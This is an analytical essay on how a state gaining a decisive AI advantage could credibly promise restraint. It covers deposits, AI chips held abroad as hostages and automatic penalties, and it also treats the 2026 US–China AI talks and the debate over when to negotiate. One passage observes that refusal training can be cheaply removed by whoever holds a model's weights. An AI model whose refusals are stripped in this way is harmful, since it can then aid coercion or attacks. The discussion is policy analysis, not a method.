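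In *After Victory* (2001), G. John Ikenberry studied how leading states used their new power after the wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. Such a state can dominate the others, withdraw, or build institutions that limit what every member can do, including itself. He calls the last choice strategic restraint. The state gives up some gains now, and in return weaker states accept an order that favors the leading state and may outlast its dominance.

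Ikenberry argues that international institutions can limit a powerful state as a constitution limits the winners of an election. The losers accept the result because the winners cannot use one victory to rule for ever. He writes that a stable order has "low returns to power and high returns to institutions" (quoted in Roland 2003). His main example is the United States, which led the creation of the United Nations, NATO and the Bretton Woods economic institutions between 1944 and 1951. He thinks democracies can bind themselves more credibly than other states. He also argues that these institutions helped persuade Soviet leaders to accept a united Germany in NATO, because they made the West less likely to exploit Soviet weakness.

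Ikenberry's leading state wants to fix the terms while they are good because it is "sitting on a declining power base", a remark of his that Henry Nau quotes in Jervis, Nau and Schweller's *Institutionalized Disagreement* (2002). A rising state expects better terms later, so it will bind itself in the same way only if it worries about an attack or about what it would lose by delaying. Ikenberry also recognizes that weaker states might refuse to join if they expect the leader to decline, since they could wait for a better deal.

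Realists doubt that such institutions bind the leader at all. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, argued that an institution can bind weak states if a strong state backs it, but that an institution independent of the strong state cannot bind that state. He thought America's allies trusted its intentions and did not rely on NATO to restrain it. Glaser (2019) agrees that a powerful state cannot effectively limit its own use of force when the stakes are high enough. He adds that the theory mostly concerns relations among members of the American-led order, so it explains little about relations with rivals such as the Soviet Union or China.

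Jervis concedes that an institution won't stop a major power at the moment of decision, but he thinks it can affect what that power wants and which weapons it has by then. The British, German and American armed forces disliked chemical weapons and neglected them between the wars, so the weapons were less attractive to leaders in the Second World War. West Germany did not build nuclear weapons, partly because NATO met many of its needs for security and status.

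The most useful lesson for a rising state seems to be that forgoing a weapon is more believable than promising not to use it. A state can break a promise not to use a weapon overnight, but a state that never developed the weapon needs time to build it, and its rival may notice. Advanced AI could shorten that time.

### Why a decisive advantage removes the penalty

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell and Oliver Guest, considers the hardest case, in which the United States acquires AI that would let it subjugate its rivals. In their model, a promise not to do so holds only if the United States would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination. They call the difficulty of meeting this condition the power shift problem.

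Suppose the rising state leaves a deposit with a third party and loses it if it breaks the deal. Breaking the deal would raise its share of the prize from 0.77 to 0.80, a gain of 0.03 per period. At a discount factor of 0.9, that gain is worth 0.3 of one period's prize in total, so a deposit slightly larger than 0.3 is enough. If the rising state could take everything instead, it would gain 0.23 per period, or 2.3 in total. If AI had also made the prize ten times as large, the total gain would be 23 times today's one-period prize, and the deposit would have to be nearly 80 times as large as in the first case.

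Other penalties for breaking a promise weaken just as the temptation to break it grows. Foreign governments normally punish a broken promise by withholding future trade or cooperation, but a dominant state may no longer need either. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the United States gained from it.

A state's intentions can also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. A president who sincerely promises restraint may lose the next election or may want something different once domination becomes easy.

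A state also cannot prove its good intentions just by spending money. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 2 to a restrained government and 5 to one that plans to dominate its rivals later. The aggressive government would pay any sum that the restrained one would pay to look harmless. Once either government has spent the money, the spending has no further effect on whether that government keeps its word.

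### What Washington could do now

Patell and Guest suggest several steps that need no new technology. They doubt any one would be enough, but think several together might be.

| Step | What it would cost the United States | Why it might fail later |
|---|---|---|
| Regular assurances from diplomats | Very little | An aggressive government would say the same |
| Senior officials with a record of restraint | A narrower choice of candidates | They may leave office or change their minds |
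| Public rules and audits for the government's own AI | Slower use of its best systems | A government can change its rules |
| More oversight by Congress of secret weapons programmes | Rivals may conclude that new AI weapons are coming | Congress may favour using the weapons |
| A duty to consult Congress before a first strike | Less speed and secrecy | Short or covert attacks may escape the duty |

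Consulting Congress is the most substantial of these steps, because it would give people outside the president's control a chance to object. But much would depend on the wording of the law. A 2014 bill defined significant armed conflict as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. An attack with AI-enabled weapons might not meet that definition, because it could involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Presidents can also delay telling most of Congress about covert action, in some cases indefinitely. Congress has tried to tighten the rules on war powers several times in recent years, but none of the bills that Patell and Guest cite became law.

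Diplomacy is weak evidence of what a government will do once it has much more power, but it can be repeated. Regular meetings give Beijing a chance to notice if American officials change their aims. They also help Washington find out before a crisis whether its assurances are working.

### Shared benefits, deposits and guarantors

A rising state could share what it gains from AI, such as new treatments for disease. This gives its rival a reason to prefer peace, but it doesn't bind the rising state, which can stop sharing. A shared benefit makes the promise more believable only if the rising state would also lose something by breaking it. Suppose it earned 0.05 of the prize per period from trade that would end with a breach. It would then keep a deal that gave it 0.77 if breaking the deal would give it 0.80, but not if it could take everything.

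Patell and Guest think that even a dominant United States would lose something by ruling as a tyrant instead of outgrowing its rivals. They doubt this loss alone would make a promise credible.

An outside guarantor can be weaker than the rising state if it controls something the rising state values. Patell and Guest's most practical version of this idea uses AI chips. The United States would keep many of its chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Chips suit this purpose better than money because the United States would eventually want its money back and could break its promise once it had it, whereas it could leave the chips abroad indefinitely and still use them.

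A deposit large enough to restrain a dominant country may be politically impossible to secure before it becomes dominant. Chips also lose value as newer ones appear, so the United States would have to keep renewing the deposit. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts. But a government on the verge of world domination seems unlikely to stop to avoid losing artefacts.

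The United States might also take the deposit back by force. The host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw an attack on the rival, so the United States would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time. This makes a breach harder, but only if the host is willing to defy the most powerful country in the world. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such arrangements today, and are not sure that it should.

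### Limits built into AI and weapons

A technical limit could make a breach impossible, so that no penalty is needed. One proposal is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, the document in which a developer describes how an AI system should behave. The system would then refuse to help subjugate another country, whoever gave the order.

Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse prohibited requests reliably. Anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also cheaply undo some of the training that makes it refuse. A government that controlled the weights could therefore remove this limit when it mattered most. Limits built into the chips might be harder to remove, but the technology could take several years to develop. A rival would also have to check that the United States had no secret data centre running a model without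 the limits.

Even a perfect limit on one system might not last. The system could help design a more capable successor without the limit, or do ordinary research that others turned into weapons. A limit broad enough to prevent this might also block valuable science. And making a limit permanent would make it harder for developers to correct an AI system whose goals turned out to be wrong.

Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that can fire only after an attack, an idea they trace to Eric Drexler. Such weapons would have to make up a large part of the arsenal, or the United States could attack with the rest. The owner might also fake an attack to unlock the weapons, and an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. A limit on where a weapon works is easier to enforce, because the weapon only has to determine its location, not who started the war.

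Another possibility is an automatic punishment, such as cutting the power to military data centres if sensors detect an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a rough precedent. If a participant reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A similar way to cancel the punishment could let a dominant state escape it, but without one, a false alarm could disable a country's defences.

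### When a partial promise is enough

A promise doesn't have to be fully convincing to reduce the risk of an attack. Rivals may doubt that AI can confer decisive power, that the United States will get it, or that Washington would use it against them. In the earlier example of a preventive attack, the trailing state attacked if the risk of nuclear war was below about 4.7 per cent. If American assurances convinced it that there was only a 50 per cent chance the United States would use decisive power against it, that threshold would fall to about 2.3 per cent.

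The promise may also only need to last until the rival catches up. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally pledge not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that Washington show restraint in using new capabilities. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. But if he is right that AI will advance gradually and unevenly, each side could see how the other uses modest advantages while it can still punish a breach.

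### Leaving less to fight over

A rising state can sometimes deter an attack without promising anything. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, study a rising state that can remove a wasteful trade barrier at no cost. Removing it would enlarge the market the two states share, but would also give the declining state more to win by fighting.

Suppose the market is worth 1 per period without the barrier and 0.7 with it. The declining state has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war today and 60 per cent from the next period on. A war costs each side 0.1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the winner keeps the whole market. Liu and Wen assume that a war would leave the barrier in place permanently. If the states stay at peace, the rising state removes the barrier next period, once power has shifted.

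| | Barrier removed today | Barrier kept until next period |
|---|---|---|
| War today, worth to the declining state | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Best peace the rising state can offer it | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| Result | War | Peace |
| Rising state's total | 1.9 | 4.2 |

The barrier wastes 0.3 today but reduces the value of victory by much more. The declining state therefore accepts a payment of only 0.19 today. In this example, the barrier must waste at least 23 per cent of the market, or the declining state will fight anyway. The rising state must also prefer this arrangement to removing the barrier and fighting over the larger market, and it may not if war does little damage.

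The result depends on the assumption that the winner cannot remove the barrier after the war. If the winner could easily open the market itself, the barrier would not deter anyone. Liu and Wen say that the result still holds if war only makes efficient trade much less likely.

Liu and Wen use the model to explain trade between the United States and China, treating a trade war as the preventive war. Before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, trade barriers kept the shared market small, so the United States had little to gain from a trade war. Trade then grew rapidly, China became stronger, and the United States began a trade war in 2018. But the rising state in the model would have foreseen this, so China should have kept its barriers unless it preferred a trade war. Liu and Wen reply that the size and speed of the expansion surprised everyone. That is plausible, but the model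 assumes that both states know how far power will shift.

The tactic would probably do little to protect an AI project. It works against a rival that wants to take over a market. But a rival that fears advanced AI may only want to destroy the data centres, and it can do that even if they would be worth little to it afterwards.

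## Whether the United States should make China an offer now or later

Washington could make China an offer on AI now, or try to widen its lead first and negotiate from a stronger position. In November 2026 it did some of both, tightening its chip controls three days before Trump met Xi for talks that included AI. The two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither has agreed to limit what it builds.

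### What the two governments have agreed

The Biden administration held only one round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in 2024, and the two sides came with different agendas. Later that year both governments agreed that a human would always make the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* quotes the US Trade Representative saying export controls were not on the agenda for AI. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue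 under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The trade label may matter, because China can raise chip controls more easily in trade talks than in safety talks.

Xi visited the White House a few days later. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), he said the two countries should use their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other, and offered to continue the dialogue and work with the United States against the misuse of AI. That morning Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (Roytburg (2026), *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term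 for AI, and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. They had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". But a week later, neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

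It is unclear whether the November session took place separately from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on the 19th. The official Chinese account of that meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), does not mention a separate session. It reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI risks and for keeping AI under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan, but for their relationship as a whole rather than for AI specifically.

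American officials claim more. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Trump announced "joint guardrails" without giving details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). He told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimal guardrails but had not defined them, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*. In Shenzhen, however, he had told other leaders that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)).

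The Chinese account does not mention military decisions. If Bessent's version is right, the two leaders went further than McGuire had thought possible. He had called nuclear weapons "likely a class of one" because he expected neither country to give up the advantages of AI anywhere else in its armed forces. But a country gives up little by requiring human involvement if the human only approves what the AI recommends. Bessent also spoke of "any military decisions" at one point and "major" operations at another, which are very different commitments.

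### What Beijing wants from talks

Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now runs the AI Policy Network, heard the same from the Party advisers, laboratory directors and security strategists he met in China. He writes in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* that they always complained first about export controls, then about restrictions on remote computing, and then about American blacklists of Chinese companies. They then asked to change the subject from competition to managing risk.

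Beall concludes that American pressure is working. That may be true, but officials who want the controls lifted would complain to an American visitor even if the controls did little harm.

When Beall brought up US–Soviet nuclear coordination, one of his Chinese counterparts replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union". McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists distrust arms control for a similar reason. They describe it as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and they think Soviet concessions contributed to the country's decline. Bargaining theory partly supports this worry, since a state that is behind but expects to catch up would lose by freezing the gap. The worry does not apply to an alert channel, which may be why China has accepted one.

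China's foreign ministry has called American technology leaders' appeals to slow AI development "fear-mongering", The Business Times reports. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators say that Washington wanted talks because it fears it is losing the race, and that more restrictions will only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. A government that believed this would have little reason to make concessions now.

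Others in China are more positive. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) on the May summit calls the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. Beijing can also gain from safety talks that impose no limits, because if it is seen to support safety, it can more easily present American chip controls as selfish. In July it launched an international AI organisation with 29 countries, and it presents the organisation to the developing world as a way to share the technology. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg takes partly as a criticism of those controls.

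### Pressure first, then a deal

McGuire makes the main case for waiting. He accepts that the United States and China share an interest in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, but he thinks Beijing is more worried about falling further behind. He writes that an effective agreement is "unattainable" so long as China "believes it has a chance of catching up" and doesn't fear punishment for cheating.

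He sees three ways to change this. Washington could loosen its controls and hope that China keeps its promises, or wait for a crisis that shocks Beijing into cooperating. He prefers a third option, which he calls "maximum pressure":

1. The United States closes the loopholes that let China buy American chips, rent them abroad, smuggle them in or make its own with American technology.
2. The American lead grows from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four.
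3. Beijing comes to see American AI as a grave threat, and negotiates to get even modest limits on it.
4. China keeps the agreement because it fears that superior American AI would catch it cheating.

In the meantime, McGuire would allow talks about safety but keep export controls out of them.

Washington followed part of this advice with its November rule on rented chips, but China can still buy H200s with a licence. On 20 November, Trump said he would accept selling China no chips, but added that China would then make its own (KJZZ).

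Dodge and Hochberg, who reject any treaty limiting AI, also want tight controls. They see controls as a permanent substitute for a deal, whereas McGuire sees them as a way to get one. The choice between these views depends largely on whether Washington could catch China cheating. McGuire says an agreement would be impossible to verify today. He expects better American models to make cheating easier to detect, but doesn't explain how they would find a hidden data centre.

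### Does a wider lead bring a deal closer?

A wider lead doesn't make a deal easier if China still expects to catch up. Suppose the United States has a 0.6 share of bargaining power and expects to keep it, while China expects to reach an equal share after five periods. With a discount factor of 0.9 per period, the United States wants a permanent share of at least 0.60, and China will concede at most 0.54. If tighter controls raise the American share to 0.8 and China still expects to catch up in five periods, the United States wants at least 0.80 and China will concede at most 0.62, so the gap between them grows from 0.06 to 0.18.

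| American share | Least Washington accepts | Most Beijing concedes if it expects to catch up | Most Beijing concedes if it gives up hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

If Beijing still expects to catch up on the same date, the difference between the two positions triples, from 0.06 to 0.18. Washington now wants permanent compensation for a larger lead, and Beijing still thinks that lead will be gone in five periods. The controls would have to push Beijing's expected catch-up date to about fifteen periods from now to bring the difference back to 0.06.

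McGuire's strategy therefore depends on changing what Beijing expects, and it is unclear whether controls do this. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s. Bessent told CNBC that China is trying to build its own chips and is "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne). Chinese commentators who think restrictions encourage self-sufficiency could take the low orders as a sign that China needs American chips less.

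If Beijing gave up hope, it would settle for 0.2 instead of 0.4, but it would also need a reason to trust the United States. McGuire explains why China would keep such a deal, but not why the United States would. A country two years ahead could drop its own limits without much fear of punishment. This risk matters less if Washington wants the limits anyway, as it might with keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, but China would then gain little by negotiating for them.

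A campaign to widen the lead could also provoke an attack. China Books Review's *Before parity*, an essay written shortly before the May summit, warns that the further behind China thinks it is, the stronger its incentive for sabotage. In the earlier example of a preventive attack, the trailing state accepted about five times as much risk of nuclear war when the leader's chance of gaining decisive power was 50 per cent rather than 10 per cent.

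Washington has to weigh that risk against the better terms it hopes to get by waiting. Suppose it can have a permanent share of 0.6 now, or wait one period and then have 0.8. Waiting is worth 7.8 in total and the early deal 6. If nuclear war again counts as a loss of 20, Washington should take the early deal if waiting carries more than about a 6 per cent risk of nuclear war. If the controls have only an even chance of widening the lead, the threshold falls to about 3 per cent.

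These are high risks for a single decision, and Burdette and Demelash consider a preventive war unlikely in absolute terms. Fear of attack alone therefore probably does not justify a permanent settlement now. It is a better reason to take modest precautions, such as the alert channel.

### If the lead is temporary

*Before parity* makes the opposite forecast, that the American lead is "likely temporary", and argues that Washington should use that lead to set rules that will still suit the United States when China has caught up. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, prompted the essay. Anthropic gave a small group of institutions early access so they could repair their systems. According to the essay, the company's founder expected Chinese and open-source developers to match the model within six to twelve months.

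Settling at the peak of its lead helps the United States only if something can hold China to the terms afterwards. Suppose the American share is 0.7 now and both governments expect it to fall to 0.5 after five periods. The United States would accept a permanent share of 0.58, and China would concede that much. But once China had caught up, it could get 0.5 for itself, while the deal would leave it with 0.42. China would then be the state with reason to break the deal, and it would keep to the terms only if breaking them brought a penalty of more than 0.08 per period.

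The essay's proposal mostly avoids this problem because it wouldn't require China to accept a permanent disadvantage. When a new model crossed an agreed threshold, its developer would give others time to strengthen their defences. The United States would do this now, and China would promise to do the same if one of its models took the lead. Both governments would also refrain from targeting civilian infrastructure and try to keep the most dangerous AI away from non-state groups. Closer cooperation would depend on a measurable change in China's behaviour in cyberspace.

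However, *Before parity* warns against cooperating too early and does not call for a grand bargain. It doubts that the two governments can have a credible conversation about controlling AI until China has comparable capabilities. McGuire, by contrast, expects China to negotiate seriously only when it is far behind.

Both draw on the Cold War. McGuire notes that nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. The United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. The two governments first limited their numbers of long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in them. So they agreed on narrow measures while one was far ahead, but limited their missile forces only near parity. This fits *Before parity* somewhat better than it fits McGuire, but his point about the crisis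 also matters, because the United States had held a large lead for years without a hotline or a test ban.

### Using leverage now

Beall wants an early offer for a different reason. He thinks the United States has leverage now, because China needs American inputs to build the best AI, and that the Geneva talks produced nothing because the United States had no leverage in 2024. He proposes a "competition floor". Above the floor, the United States would compete as hard as it can and keep tightening export controls. Below it, the two countries would cooperate to reduce the risks from weapons made with AI and from AI that escapes human control.

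If the American lead is going to grow, Washington will have more leverage next year, so leverage alone is not a reason to hurry. Beall's better argument is that a dangerous model could harm both countries whichever of them built it, so both lose something by delaying even if their relative power doesn't change. His offer is also small enough that timing hardly affects the terms. He asked the leaders at the May summit for one sentence acknowledging shared risks, and for an official on each side with the authority to organise further cooperation.

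By November, Xi had publicly called for joint work against AI risks, but neither government had named anyone to run the alert channel. The leaders also met as planned after Washington tightened its chip controls. This supports Beall's idea only slightly, because China had threatened countermeasures and the trade truce was still in force.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) make an even more modest proposal in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They want the two sides to exchange technical practices without negotiating, and to keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models off the agenda. They recommend that each delegation combine senior officials with technical experts, to avoid the mismatch that stalled the Geneva talks.

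McGuire could accept most of this, because he also favours a dialogue confined to safety. The dispute over timing is therefore mainly about limits on AI itself and whether Washington should offer any restraint of its own before its lead has grown.

### When each side would keep a mutual promise

The delay proposed in *Before parity* is a useful test because it would bind whichever country was ahead. Suppose that in each period one country has the best model. If it delays to give others time to prepare, it loses 0.05 and its rival gains 0.08. If either country ever refuses to delay, the arrangement ends.

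The country that leads today will keep its promise only if it expects to benefit often enough from the other's restraint later. With a discount factor of 0.9, it must expect to lead no more than about 57 per cent of the time. The same limit applies to its rival, so both will keep the promise without outside enforcement only if each expects to lead between about 43 and 57 per cent of the time. If the delay were worth 0.2 to the country that is behind, the range would widen to 22–78 per cent.

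On these assumptions, a large and lasting lead rules out the arrangement, because the leader would always be the one holding back. If maximum pressure succeeded, it would therefore make this kind of deal harder to reach. The arrangement is easiest to sign while both governments are unsure who will be ahead in ten years, which is an argument for making the offer early. But many American officials expect to stay ahead, and they would see little value in a promise of Chinese restraint.

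The United States might still hold back if it benefited from doing so. Anthropic restricted Mythos without any treaty, partly because American companies also depend on software with undiscovered flaws. If the United States gains as much from the delay as it loses, it doesn't need China to hold back in return.

*Before parity* proposes building on this by having Anthropic's engineers use Mythos to test the software of selected Chinese companies, with their use of it capped. China would get safer software without getting the model, and Washington could stop the service at any time. But the engineers would see the flaws before they were fixed, so Beijing would have to trust an American company not to pass them to American intelligence. Iraq had a similar worry about what weapons inspectors might tell an attacker.
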